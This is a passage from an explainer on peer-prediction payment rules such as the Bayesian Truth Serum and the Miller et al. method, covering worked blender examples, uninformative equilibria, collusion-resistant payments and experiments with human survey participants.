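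An answer that is independent of what the *other* respondent knows could still depend on the respondent's own signal. Alice might know something that is unrelated to anything Bob knows, and reveal it without helping him to predict her. The blender example leaves no room for this. Let x be the probability that Alice answers "yes" after the signal "yes", and y the probability that she answers "yes" after the signal "no". Her answers are uniform from Bob's point of view only if

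0.757x + 0.243y = 0.5 and 0.567x + 0.433y = 0.5.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y, and both must then equal 0.5. So she ignores her signal, and the shop learns nothing about the blender.

Under this rule, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest only if honest answers already look uniform to the other respondent. But peer prediction relies on one person's experience being evidence about another's. This rule penalizes respondents for that connection, and they can avoid the penalty by answering at random.

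The problem is worse for questions with open-ended answers, such as the circle puzzle. If Alice can write any whole number, Bob must give some numbers probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Whatever he predicts, she can find an answer that he considers less likely than her last one, so her possible gain has no upper limit and the game has no equilibrium.

The rule also goes wrong when nobody lies. Suppose that each respondent reports her signal honestly, knows nothing relevant beyond it, and predicts correctly. Alice's average payment is then her uncertainty to Bob minus his uncertainty to her, which simplifies to

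H(A | B) − H(B | A) = H(A) − H(B).

The information that the two answers share cancels out, leaving only how varied Alice's answers are compared with Bob's. Suppose Bob is an ordinary blender buyer, and Alice has confused the blender with another product, so her sincere answers are "yes" half the time and have nothing to do with the blender. She earns 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 on average, and Bob loses the same amount, even though only he knows anything about the blender.

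### Two reports, two choices

The strategy works because the answer and the prediction are separate choices. Kong and Schoenebeck made this explicit in their 2016 paper on equilibrium selection, where each report consists of a signal and a forecast, and a strategy may choose any such pair after any signal. If a respondent's payment is the sum of one part for her prediction and another for her answer, each based on a comparison with other people's reports, she can maximise the two parts separately. A proper scoring rule makes an honest prediction her best choice, but it does not affect her choice of answer.

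An organiser might respond by dropping the reward for being unpredictable and paying only for predictions. This also fails, though less badly, because Alice's payment no longer depends on her answer. As with a flat fee, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is every other way of answering, as long as the predictions match it.

In practice, some small consideration will decide whether people answer truthfully. They may be honest, since many people prefer to tell the truth when they lose nothing by it. But Kong and Schoenebeck point out that people may lie to protect their privacy or because a lie now will benefit them later. If a truthful answer to a survey about crime carries even a slight risk of embarrassment, a payment for predictions does not offset that risk.

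Paying for predictions gives Alice a reason to try the blender before she responds, but it doesn't make her report truthfully whether she is satisfied. Her expected logarithmic score is −0.611 if she predicts from the prior alone and −0.593 if she first finds out whether she is satisfied. The improvement is small, but extra information provably never lowers the expected score.

Her prediction might make her answer unnecessary, because a shop that knows the prior can infer her signal from it (0.757 if she is satisfied, 0.567 if she is not). But this works only while she expects the other answers to be honest. If every buyer flips a coin half the time and is honest the other half, the best predictions are 0.629 and 0.533, which halves the gap between them. If every buyer always flips a coin, both predictions are 0.5 and reveal nothing about her signal. Honest predictions are only as informative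 as the answers, and this payment does nothing to keep the answers informative.

### What the payment for an answer must do

A repair has to make the expected payment for an answer depend on the respondent's signal, so that the honest answer pays more. With two possible answers, we can check this by calculating, for each signal, how much more a buyer expects to earn from answering "yes" than "no". The difference must be positive if she is satisfied and negative if she is not. In the blender example, if everyone else is honest, the differences are as follows.

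| What the organiser pays for | Signal "yes" | Signal "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement, one dollar per match | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| Being unpredictable, logarithmic rule | −0.93 | −0.76 |
| Agreement, one dollar for "yes" and two for "no" | +0.27 | −0.30 |

Under plain agreement, being satisfied increases what a buyer gains by answering "yes", as it should. But a dissatisfied buyer also gains by answering "yes", so she lies. Under the reward for being unpredictable, both buyers do better to answer "no", and being satisfied wrongly strengthens that incentive. If a buyer is satisfied, Bob is more likely to be satisfied too and to confidently expect a "yes" from her.

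Doubling the payment for a matching "no" means that both kinds of buyer expect to earn more from the truth than from a lie, as long as the others are truthful. A dissatisfied buyer expects 87 cents from the truth and 57 cents from a lie, and a satisfied buyer expects 76 cents from the truth and 49 cents from a lie. The organiser sets the payments by using the prior to work out what each buyer would predict, without asking for a prediction.

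But the payments have to fit the prior. In this example, a matching "no" must pay between 1.31 and 3.12 times as much as a matching "yes". If a bad blender satisfied eight buyers in ten instead of five, a matching "no" would have to pay between 5 and 5.8 times as much. At two dollars, the dissatisfied buyers would go back to answering "yes". An organiser who doesn't know the prior has to get the same information from the respondents. The Bayesian Truth Serum does this by asking for predictions and paying for the answer separately, while Qiu's second attempt has an interpreter turn each answer into a prediction.

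## The first payment rules for honest answers, 2004 to 2005

In 2004, Prelec published the Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment rule for an organiser who doesn't know the prior. In 2005, Miller and colleagues showed how an organiser who knows the prior can choose payments that reward honesty, for any number of possible answers. Under both rules, a buyer who predicts honestly but answers at random loses money if everyone else is honest.

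### The peer-prediction method

Under the method of Miller and colleagues, a buyer gives only her answer and never states a prediction. The shop does the rest:

1. It picks another buyer as her peer.
2. It uses the prior and Bayes' rule to work out what someone with the signal she reported would predict about the peer.
3. It scores that prediction against the peer's actual answer with a proper scoring rule.

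In the blender example, the logarithmic rule gives these scores:

| Her answer | Implied chance of a "yes" from the peer | Score if the peer says "yes" | Score if the peer says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.757 | −0.278 | −1.415 |
| "No" | 0.567 | −0.568 | −0.836 |

A buyer who answers "no" scores higher when her peer answers "yes" than when her peer answers "no", because even a dissatisfied buyer thinks a "yes" is more likely. The method therefore doesn't reward agreement. Compared with answering "yes", answering "no" lowers her score if the peer answers "yes" but reduces her loss if the peer answers "no".

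If the peer is honest, a satisfied buyer expects −0.554 from telling the truth and −0.633 from lying. A dissatisfied buyer expects −0.684 from the truth and −0.771 from a lie, as worked out earlier. If either buyer chooses a report by flipping a coin, the expected payment is lower than for the truth by half the difference, about 0.04.

The general proof is short. Let g(x | s) be the probability that the peer has signal x, given that the buyer has signal s. If the peer is honest, this is also the probability that the peer *answers* x. A buyer with signal s who answers a receives the score for the forecast g(x | a). By answering a instead of s, she changes her expected score by

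Σ g(x | s) ln [g(x | a) / g(x | s)],

where the sum runs over the peer's possible answers x. For any positive z, ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. The change is therefore at most

Σ g(x | s) [g(x | a) / g(x | s) − 1] = Σ g(x | a) − Σ g(x | s) = 1 − 1 = 0.

It is zero only if the two forecasts are identical, which stochastic relevance rules out unless a = s, so every lie lowers her expected score. Miller and colleagues prove the same result for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only the true forecast maximizes the expected score.

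The proof uses g inside the logarithm for the shop's calculation of what an answer implies, and outside it for the buyer's belief about her peer. The proof works only if both are the same function, so the buyers must share a prior and the shop must know it. It also assumes that the peer is honest, because it treats the peer's answer as the peer's signal.

### Paying for effort

The buyer doesn't have to do these calculations, but she has to trust the shop to do them correctly. She also has to try the blender properly, which takes effort. If she doesn't, her best option is to answer "yes", which scores −0.619 on average. Trying the blender and answering honestly scores −0.593, only 0.026 more. Miller and colleagues point out that the shop can multiply all the payments until the difference outweighs her effort. If avoiding that effort is worth a dollar to her, each point of score has to be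 worth more than $38.

This can be expensive. Suppose the shop pays $40 a point and adds a constant so that no buyer owes it money. An honest buyer then receives about $33 on average for a dollar's worth of effort. Miller and colleagues show that a shop with at least three buyers can recover the money by charging each buyer the score of another buyer whose payment she cannot influence. The payments then sum to zero, but some honest buyers lose money, and honest buyers on average earn nothing for their effort.

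When reviews appear one after another, the shop can score each reviewer against the next one, updating the prior after every review, but the last reviewer has nobody after her. She has no reason to be careful or honest, so the reviewer before her has no reliable peer, and the incentive can fail in the same way for every earlier reviewer. Miller and colleagues suggest holding back the last three reviews and scoring them against each other in a ring.

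### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec's rule replaces the shop's knowledge of the prior with a second question. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. Let X(j) be the share who actually answer j, y(j) the share that a particular respondent predicts, and Y(j) the geometric average of everyone's predictions (the average taken on a logarithmic scale). A respondent who answers a receives

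ln [X(a) / Y(a)] + α Σ X(j) ln [y(j) / X(j)].

The first term, the *information score*, is positive if her answer is more common than respondents collectively predicted. The second, the *prediction score*, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses the weight α, which must be positive. *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) gives the formula with a weight of one. At that weight everyone's scores sum to zero, because the totals of the two terms cancel.

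In a large crowd, one person's answer hardly changes X and her prediction hardly changes Y, so she can choose the two separately, as in the schemes that the random-answer strategy defeats. The prediction score is a logarithmic scoring rule, so she predicts honestly. The organiser also includes her prediction in the average used to judge other people's answers. This is how the respondents supply the information about the prior that the shop lacks.

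The information score works because people with a given signal expect it to be more common than others do. A dissatisfied buyer expects 43% of buyers to be dissatisfied. She knows that satisfied buyers predict only 24%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 33%. She therefore expects "no" to be more common than predicted. A satisfied buyer expects 76% to answer "yes" and the average prediction to be about 71%, so she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted.

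A proof for a very large crowd makes this exact. Let w be the true state of the world, and let t be the signal of another respondent, chosen at random. If everyone else is honest, the share who answer a is P(a | w), and a respondent with signal t predicts P(a | t). The information score for answering a is then the average, over the other respondents, of

ln [P(a | w) / P(a | t)] = ln [P(w | a, t) / P(w | t)].

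The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, since signals are independent once the world is known. The right-hand side measures how much an extra signal a would have raised the other respondent's probability for the true world. The denominator doesn't depend on her answer. The numerator gives her the logarithmic score for a forecast of the world based on a and t. Her expected score is highest when a is her real signal.

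For example, in a good world, one more "yes" would raise a satisfied buyer's probability that the blender is good from 0.643 to 0.764, and a dissatisfied buyer's from 0.167 to 0.265. The information score for "yes" in that world is 0.202, which is the average of the logarithms of the two ratios of new to old probability, with weights 0.9 and 0.1.

### The random answer against the serum

The information scores in both worlds, when everyone else is honest, are as follows.

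| World and answer | Actual share | Geometric average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, "yes" | 0.900 | 0.736 | 0.202 |
| Good, "no" | 0.100 | 0.257 | −0.945 |
| Bad, "yes" | 0.500 | 0.655 | −0.270 |
| Bad, "no" | 0.500 | 0.324 | 0.433 |

A buyer doesn't know which world she is in, so she weighs the scores by her own probabilities. After a "yes" she gives the good world 0.643, and the truth earns her

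0.643 × 0.202 + 0.357 × (−0.270) = 0.03.

The same calculation for each signal gives the expected information score of any way of answering:

| How she answers | Signal "yes" | Signal "no" | Average over both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| By flipping a coin | −0.21 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Always "yes" | 0.03 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| Always "no" | −0.45 | 0.20 | −0.26 |
| Swapping "yes" and "no" | −0.45 | −0.19 | −0.37 |

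A lone deviator who predicts honestly but flips a coin for her answer therefore loses 0.23 on average. Her prediction score stays the same, so nothing makes up for the loss. Under the reward for being unpredictable, she gained 0.21 from the same coin flip while the other respondent still expected honesty.

An honest respondent can still get a negative score. Prelec shows that when everyone is honest and the weight is one, a respondent's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state of the world, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. In a good world, each satisfied buyer scores 0.13 and each dissatisfied buyer scores −1.21. The dissatisfied buyer told the truth and predicted as well as she could, but she had one of the few faulty blenders and concluded from it that the design was probably bad. In a bad world, she scores 0.42 and a satisfied buyer scores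 −0.42.

### What Prelec's theorem claims

Prelec proved that in an infinitely large sample, honesty in both answers and predictions is the only strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium, apart from relabelled versions of it. The theorem assumes that respondents share a prior over the possible distributions of signals, that different signals lead to different expectations of the distribution, and that respondents want only to maximise their scores.

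The infinite sample matters because in a small group a respondent's own answer makes that answer more common, and her prediction shifts the average prediction. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes (2012) note that the serum guarantees honesty only when there are enough respondents. They removed this limit for yes/no questions in a separate paper.

The theorem covers only *strict* equilibria, which leaves out many others. For example, if every buyer flips a coin to choose an answer and predicts an even split, both answers score zero and nobody gains by changing alone. This equilibrium isn't strict, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. The result that a random answer loses money holds only if the other respondents are honest.

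### When the shop has the wrong prior

The serum doesn't require the shop to supply a prior, but the peer-prediction method does, and the shop may get it wrong. Suppose buyers still think that a blender is equally likely to be good or bad, while the shop puts the chance of a good one at 0.9. The shop then treats "yes" as a forecast that another buyer is satisfied with probability 0.877, and "no" as a forecast of 0.757. A satisfied buyer's own forecast is exactly 0.757, so she gets her best expected score by answering "no". A dissatisfied buyer's forecast is lower still, so she also does best by answering "no", and the shop receives only complaints.

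If a shop instead puts the chance at 0.1, everyone answers "yes", because the shop treats "yes" as a forecast of 0.567, which is what a dissatisfied buyer believes.

Smaller errors leave honesty as the buyer's best choice, since she has only two forecasts to choose from and picks the one she expects to score better. With the logarithmic rule, this holds in this example as long as the shop puts the chance of a good blender between about 0.19 and 0.76. The range narrows if the signals are less informative about the product, because the forecasts of satisfied and dissatisfied buyers are then closer together.

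Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from old reviews. A site could sort products into nine types, from those that 10% of customers rate highly to those that 90% do, and count how many past products fall into each. Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular. If customers wrote the old reviews honestly without being paid, the site doesn't need a payment rule, and if the reviews were dishonest, they give the wrong prior. The objection is strong, but it doesn't account for sites that once had honest reviewers and have since lost them, or that can pay for a few trustworthy reviews to start with.

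### When buyers disagree with each other

Neither early rule works well when buyers start from different priors. Suppose a loyal customer thinks there is a 0.9 chance that anything from this brand is good, and she knows that everyone else has the usual prior of one half. When her blender fails, she lowers her estimate only to 0.643 and still expects her peer to be satisfied with probability 0.757. Under the peer-prediction method, the shop assigns that same forecast to a "yes" answer, so she answers "yes" even though her blender doesn't work.

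Under the serum, the information scores are the same for her as for anyone else, but she calculates her expected score from her own beliefs. She expects 0.03 from "yes" and −0.45 from "no", as a satisfied buyer with the usual prior does, so she lies again. A sceptic whose prior is 0.1 and who likes her blender will answer "no" under either rule. In this example, honesty is a lone buyer's best choice under the peer-prediction method if her prior is between about 0.28 and 0.78, and under the serum if it is between about 0.25 and 0.75. Asking respondents for predictions means the shop doesn't need to know the prior, but it hardly widens the range of priors for which a buyer does best by being honest.

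Private knowledge about the *other respondents* has a similar effect. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a panel who can guess how the computer scientists will judge a proposal. If the organiser asks only for her own opinion, she may misreport it so that the forecast her report implies comes closer to what she expects of them. In an extreme case, an employee who knows what the boss thinks will report some of the boss's opinion as her own, and no scoring rule can separate the two opinions. Miller and colleagues recommend asking about every aspect that might help a respondent predict her peers, such as a restaurant's food, decor and service.

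They also suggest letting respondents report their own priors, preferably before they try the product, because they may revise those priors afterwards without noticing. For a full model of the blender, respondents would have to report how likely each state of the world is and how often buyers are satisfied in each state. Witkowski and Parkes's simplest rule requires only two forecasts of a peer's signal, one made before the respondent uses the product and one after. The rule infers her own signal from the direction of the change.

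In the example, the loyal customer's forecast falls from 0.86 to 0.757 when her blender fails, and the sceptic's rises from 0.54 to 0.567 when hers works. The loyal customer's forecast is still the higher one, so the second forecasts alone would mislead the shop, but the direction of each change shows whose blender worked. The rule needs no shared prior, but the shop must reach buyers before they use the product. The rule also handles only two possible signals, and each respondent must still believe that her peer is honest.

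### Honest most of the time

An organiser might want to avoid these extra questions without having to know the prior. Radanovic and Faltings (2018), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, study what an organiser can achieve when respondents share a prior, the organiser knows little about it, and the form asks only for an answer. They had proved in an earlier paper that no single payment rule of this kind makes honesty from everyone a strict equilibrium for every possible set of shared beliefs.

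The earlier example showed that when payments reward matching answers, no ratio of payments suits both the usual blender and one that satisfies eight buyers in ten even when its design is bad. The same holds for any other payments. Let D(p) be how much more a buyer expects to earn from "yes" than from "no" when she thinks her peer will answer "yes" with probability p. For fixed payments, the graph of D against p is a straight line. In the usual example, honesty requires D to be negative at 0.567 and positive at 0.757, so the line slopes upwards and D stays positive above 0.757. A dissatisfied buyer of the second blender expects a "yes" from her peer with probability 0.833, where D is positive, so she lies.

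Radanovic and Faltings therefore let the organiser search for suitable payments. They start from the peer truth serum, a rule that pays for matching answers, and pays more for rarer ones. If the organiser guesses that a share P of the answers will be "yes", a matching "yes" pays 1/P and a matching "no" pays 1/(1 − P), up to an added constant and a scaling factor. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) mainly studies the case where the guess is close to the respondents' common prior.

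In the blender example, honesty is an equilibrium if P lies between 0.567, a dissatisfied buyer's forecast, and 0.757, a satisfied buyer's. If P is lower, a matching "yes" pays so well that the natural outcome is for everyone to answer "yes", or "no" if P is higher.

An older remedy, proposed by Jurca and Faltings, is to publish the running share of "yes" answers and use it as the guess. When the share is 50%, everyone answers "yes", which raises it until honest answers earn more than lies. But if the blender is good, honest answers then push the share towards 90%, and buyers who still held their original beliefs would switch to "no" once it passed 75.7%. As Radanovic and Faltings point out, the remedy therefore relies on respondents learning from the published figure.

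Their own method, AdaPTS, does not require respondents to learn from one another. It tries different guesses on successive small groups and measures how often the members of each group disagree. When a guess is bad, nearly everyone gives the same answer, so frequent disagreement indicates that people are reporting their different signals. The method then uses the guesses that produce the most disagreement more and more often, following a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

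The rule cannot stop testing the other guesses altogether, because the early results may have been a fluke, and groups that receive a bad guess have a reason to lie. Radanovic and Faltings prove that in some equilibrium the expected number of dishonest reports grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of respondents, and that no rule using equally limited information can improve on that rate. The logarithm only doubles when the number of respondents goes from a thousand to a million, so as more people respond, the dishonest share shrinks towards zero and the overall distribution of answers becomes accurate. However, the organiser cannot tell which individual reports to believe.

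At least one of the guesses has to fall within the honest range. For the usual blender, trying 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 is enough, since 0.6 and 0.7 both work. If a bad blender satisfies eight buyers in ten, the honest range runs only from 0.833 to 0.853, and none of those guesses falls within it. The organiser therefore still needs a rough idea of how narrow the range might be.

Whether disagreement indicates honesty also depends on how people lie. Radanovic and Faltings exclude respondents who set out to mislead, and assume that dishonest respondents leave some of the possible answers unused, as when everyone says "yes". But buyers who flip coins use both answers and disagree half the time, more often than honest buyers of a good blender, who disagree only 18% of the time. If everyone flips a coin whenever the guess is 0.5, both answers pay the same on average and nobody gains by stopping.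 AdaPTS would then treat the coin flips as honest answers and settle on 0.5, the guess that produces them.

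## When everyone lies together: theory and experiments since 2005

Under the payment rules of 2004 and 2005, a buyer does best by answering honestly if the other buyers do. But both rules also have *uninformative equilibria*, in which nobody's answer depends on her signal and nobody gains by being the only one to change her answer. In some of these, buyers earn at least as much as they would if everyone were honest.

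### What a group earns by lying

Suppose all the blender buyers say "yes" whatever happens to their blenders, so the shop learns nothing from their reports. Under the peer-prediction method with logarithmic scoring, a buyer who knows that her peer will say "yes" scores −0.278 if she says "yes" too and −0.568 if she says "no", so she says "yes" even if her blender has burnt out. Buyers in an honest group average −0.593. At $40 a point, as in the earlier example, each buyer earns about $12.60 more in the lying group than in the honest one.

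Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, worked out all the equilibria of this method for yes/no questions on which a respondent's signal makes her expect more of the same from others. There are always between seven and nine. The blender example has seven:

| What the buyers do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone says "yes" | −0.278 |
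| Satisfied buyers say "yes", dissatisfied buyers say "yes" 23% of the time | −0.541 |
| Everyone is honest | −0.593 |
| Dissatisfied buyers say "yes", satisfied buyers say "yes" 56% of the time | −0.629 |
| Everyone ignores her signal and says "yes" 67% of the time | −0.657 |
| Dissatisfied buyers say "no", satisfied buyers say "yes" 88% of the time | −0.671 |
| Everyone says "no" | −0.836 |

All seven depend on one break-even point. A buyer does better to say "yes" if she thinks the probability that her peer will say "yes" is above 0.666, and "no" if she thinks it is lower. When everyone is honest, satisfied buyers put this probability at 0.757 and dissatisfied buyers put it at 0.567, so both do better to tell the truth.

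A few careless buyers can make honesty collapse, even without a conspiracy. If 23% of the others say "yes" regardless, a dissatisfied buyer who knows about them expects a "yes" with probability 0.666. With any more of them, she does better to say "yes" too. A satisfied buyer's forecast falls to the break-even point if only 12% of the others always say "no".

The Bayesian Truth Serum has a different weakness. In the equilibrium described earlier, every buyer flips a coin and predicts an even split. Their predictions are also perfect, so everyone's total score is 0.

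Honest buyers may earn no more than the coin-flippers. They average 0.084 on the information score, but because their predictions are imperfect, they lose 0.084α on the prediction score, where α is that score's weight. When α is one, they average exactly 0, even though they made the effort to try the blender. When α is higher, they earn less than the coin-flippers.

An organiser can avoid this by choosing a weight below one. Prelec proved, as Kong and colleagues note, that in an infinitely large crowd no equilibrium gives respondents a higher expected information score than honesty does, although some may give an equal one.

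### Why every form has an uninformative equilibrium

Waggoner and Chen showed that organisers can hardly ever avoid uninformative equilibria altogether. If respondents had no signals, any rule that pays people by comparing their reports would define an ordinary game, in which each player picks an answer and is paid according to a table. Any equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the real survey. In such an equilibrium, the other respondents' answers don't depend on what they observed, so a respondent's signal doesn't help her predict those answers or earn more.

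By Nash's theorem, every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Any form with a fixed list of answers therefore has an uninformative equilibrium. A form can lack one only if it offers an unlimited choice of reports. The hiding game with whole numbers is an example, but it has no honest equilibrium either.

Two people can also reason their way to an uninformative outcome without agreeing on anything. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, two players earn a dollar each if they name the same shape, a star or a triangle. The world is in one of three states:

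| State | Probability | True shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Star |
| 2 | 0.35 | Triangle |
| 3 | 0.25 | Triangle |

Ann can tell state 1 from the other two, so she always knows the shape. Ben can only tell state 3 from the other two. When he can't rule out state 1, he thinks a star is slightly more likely, so he says "star". When Ann sees a triangle, she infers that the state is probably 2 and that Ben will say "star", so she says "star" too. Ben can follow this reasoning, so he also says "star" every time. Even in state 3, where both know the shape is a triangle, both say "star".

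The theorem does not determine how much an uninformative equilibrium pays or how easily people find it. Designers have tried to change both.

### Payments that resist collusion

In papers from 2007 and 2009, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings looked for payments that would stop respondents from profiting by all giving the same answer. They kept the assumption that the organiser knows the prior. The conditions for a truthful equilibrium are linear in the payments, so a computer can search the payment tables that satisfy them for one that also discourages unanimous answers.

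The search fails if each payment depends on only one peer. To see why, suppose a buyer could learn her peer's answer before choosing her own. She would earn at least as much as she does by relying on her signal. If the peer's answer is "yes", her best payment is the one she would get if everyone always said "yes", and the same holds for "no". The honest average therefore can't exceed a weighted average of the two unanimous payments, so at least one of them is as good as honesty. In the blender example, this weighted average is

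0.7 × (−0.278) + 0.3 × (−0.836) = −0.446,

compared with −0.593 for honesty.

With at least four respondents, the organiser can make each payment depend on all the others' reports. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, used two such tables in an experiment in which four players each report having received one of two sweets, M&M's or gummy bears. The payments, in dollars, depend on how many of the other three report M&M's:

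| Others who report M&M's | Unstable unanimity: report M&M's | Unstable unanimity: report gummy bears | Low-paid unanimity: report M&M's | Low-paid unanimity: report gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Both tables pay the most to a player who agrees with most but not all of the others. Under the unstable-unanimity table, if all four report M&M's, each earns 80 cents, but anyone who switches earns 90. Under the low-paid table, nobody gains by leaving a unanimous group, but its members earn only 15 cents each, compared with an average of 50 cents for honest players.

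Neither table removes every uninformative equilibrium. Under the unstable-unanimity table, in one such equilibrium three players always report M&M's and the fourth always reports gummy bears. The three earn $1.50 each, and the fourth earns 90 cents, about what honesty pays. Everyone flipping a coin is also an equilibrium, and it pays 81 cents. Gao and colleagues add that no four-player table of this kind can remove both the unanimous equilibria and the three-to-one equilibria.

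Jurca and Faltings left open how to deal with respondents who randomise. They also considered respondents who can share their earnings, or who agree on their answers after seeing their signals. Kong and colleagues report that Jurca and Faltings found there will always be several equilibria in the last case.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues leave the other equilibria in place and make them pay less than honesty. They do this in two steps.

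The first step deals with equilibria in which answers still depend on signals, such as the one in which dissatisfied buyers say "yes" 23% of the time. In one version of their rule, a matching "no" pays 1, a mismatch pays nothing, and a matching "yes" pays an amount calculated from the buyers' forecasts. For the blender, this is

√[(0.433 × 0.243) / (0.567 × 0.757)] = 0.495.

This is almost the same as the earlier example, which paid one dollar for a matching "yes" and two for a matching "no". Buyers average 0.392 when they report honestly and 0.382 in the highest-paying of the other equilibria that depend on signals.

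But buyers who always say "no" still earn 1, so the second step is to penalise a respondent whenever all the *other* respondents give the same answer. Her own answer doesn't affect her penalty, so the penalty doesn't change which answer is best for her, and every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. A unanimous group always pays the penalty, but a large honest group hardly ever does. With 100 buyers and a penalty of 2, buyers who always say "no" earn −1, while honest buyers still earn 0.392.

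In a small group, the penalty also applies to honest people. If five honest buyers review a good blender, each buyer's four peers all say "yes" 66% of the time. With 33 buyers, the group is large enough for some penalty to put honesty ahead of every other equilibrium, though by less than 0.01. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 respondents are enough for a product whose chance of satisfying a buyer could be anywhere between 50% and 90%. They also point out that no penalty can work with only two respondents.

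The organiser must also know the prior, and the question must have two possible answers that are not equally likely in advance. If they were equally likely, a group that swapped "yes" and "no" would look just like an honest one.

The guarantee covers only equilibria, so buyers who can share money can get around it. Suppose 98 of 100 buyers say "no" and two say "yes". For every buyer, the other 99 reports include both answers, so nobody pays the penalty, and the average payment is 0.96. This is not an equilibrium, because each of the two who say "yes" earns almost nothing and would gain by switching, but the other 98 can easily compensate them.

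### Players who could see the payments

People might not choose the report that pays best, whether or not it is honest. According to Gao and colleagues, Miller and colleagues had argued that honesty would be the natural choice, because respondents can seldom communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. Lehmann's review found little good evidence either way. The existing experiments differ importantly in what participants knew. Some participants could see how their answers determined their pay, while others were told only that honesty would pay.

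Gao and colleagues showed players the payments. They recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them a Halloween story. Children visit one of two houses, A or B, with equal probability. House A gives out M&M's 20% of the time and house B 70% of the time, and both give gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays the children according to a table.

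The instructions explained that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Players saw the payment table throughout and had to pass a quiz before starting. They played 20 or 30 rounds with the same two or three partners and saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each received a dollar plus their average payment per round.

Players completed about 100 games under each of four payment tables. Under two of the tables, a player's pay depended on matching the report of one randomly chosen partner. One paid $1.50 for matching on M&M's and $1.20 for matching on gummy bears, and the other paid $1.50 for either match. The remaining two were the four-player tables described above.

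| Payment table | Expected pay if all are honest | Actual average pay | How games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's match pays more | $0.91 | $1.13 | 46% all M&M's, about 5% honest |
| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.05 | 36% all gummy bears, under 4% honest |
| Unstable unanimity | $0.91 | $0.87 | 11% random answers, none honest |
| Low-paid unanimity | $0.50 | $0.57 | Under 2% all M&M's, none honest |

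To work out what players were doing, Gao and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each player follows one of four strategies and occasionally switches. A simpler count of matching reports gave almost the same results.

When matching on M&M's paid more, a third of the players reported M&M's throughout and another third switched to it during the game. When both matches paid the same, players had no obvious answer to settle on, and 32% of them began by reporting honestly. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and many groups drifted towards reporting them. Some players said afterwards that they had done this deliberately.

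The four-player tables prevented unanimity but did not make players honest. Under the low-paid table, this may be partly because the incentive was tiny. When everyone else is honest, a player with a gummy bear expects 39 cents from the truth and 37 cents from a lie. By the end, 26% of players under this table were reporting M&M's every time. But a weak incentive can't explain the result for the unstable-unanimity table, where the truth earns about 17 cents more than a lie. More than half of those players answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't make sense of the table.

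Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, whatever they reported. Two-thirds of them reported their sweets honestly in every round, compared with about 15% in the game where the M&M's match paid more.

This is strong evidence that people who understand the payments can find a profitable lie, but the setting made it easy. Players had many rounds to learn what their partners were doing, whereas a buyer usually reviews a blender once, among strangers. Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, though a real organiser would want to tell them. The flat-fee players, unlike the rest, also had no partners to watch, so the payments may not explain the whole gap.

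Telling the truth about a sweet also takes no effort, so people paid a flat fee had little reason to lie. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort. A flat fee would do worse on those tasks, because people would skip the work. But under peer prediction, people could also skip the work by agreeing on a fixed answer, so they would be more tempted to lie together.

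### Participants who heard only that honesty pays

Experiments with the Bayesian Truth Serum have mostly kept the scoring formula secret from participants. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, and what share of others they thought would claim to recognise each. A third of the items were made up, so any claim to recognise those was false, whether from vanity or carelessness.

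Participants in the serum group heard that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, and that the top third of scorers would each win $25. In the control group, a random third won $25. Some people in each group also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

| Invented items "recognised" | Control group | Serum group |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for claims | 20% | 14% |
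| 10 cents per claim | 42% | 14% |

The serum group still recognised about as many real items as the control group did without payment for claims, so they had not simply become reluctant to say "yes". They also took longer to answer. In another experiment, 70 people earned 15 cents per claim. Those who had signed an honesty oath claimed 52% of the invented items, while those under the serum claimed 21%.

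But these results could come from the announcement rather than the scores. Weaver and Prelec therefore ran a version in which they showed 27 people what each answer earned, without explaining the payments or asking for honesty. Participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they claimed no more than people who had heard about the serum. So people can learn from payments alone to tell the truth.

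However, the 27 participants could not have made false claims pay by lying together, because their payments were based on the final scores of an earlier group, most of whom had rejected the invented items. Another result from the first experiment suggests that the serum might reward false claims if a whole group made them. Weaver and Prelec calculated serum scores for the control participants who earned 10 cents per claim, but didn't pay them based on those scores. In that group, claiming an invented item scored +0.23 on average and rejecting it scored +0.08, because so many people made false claims.

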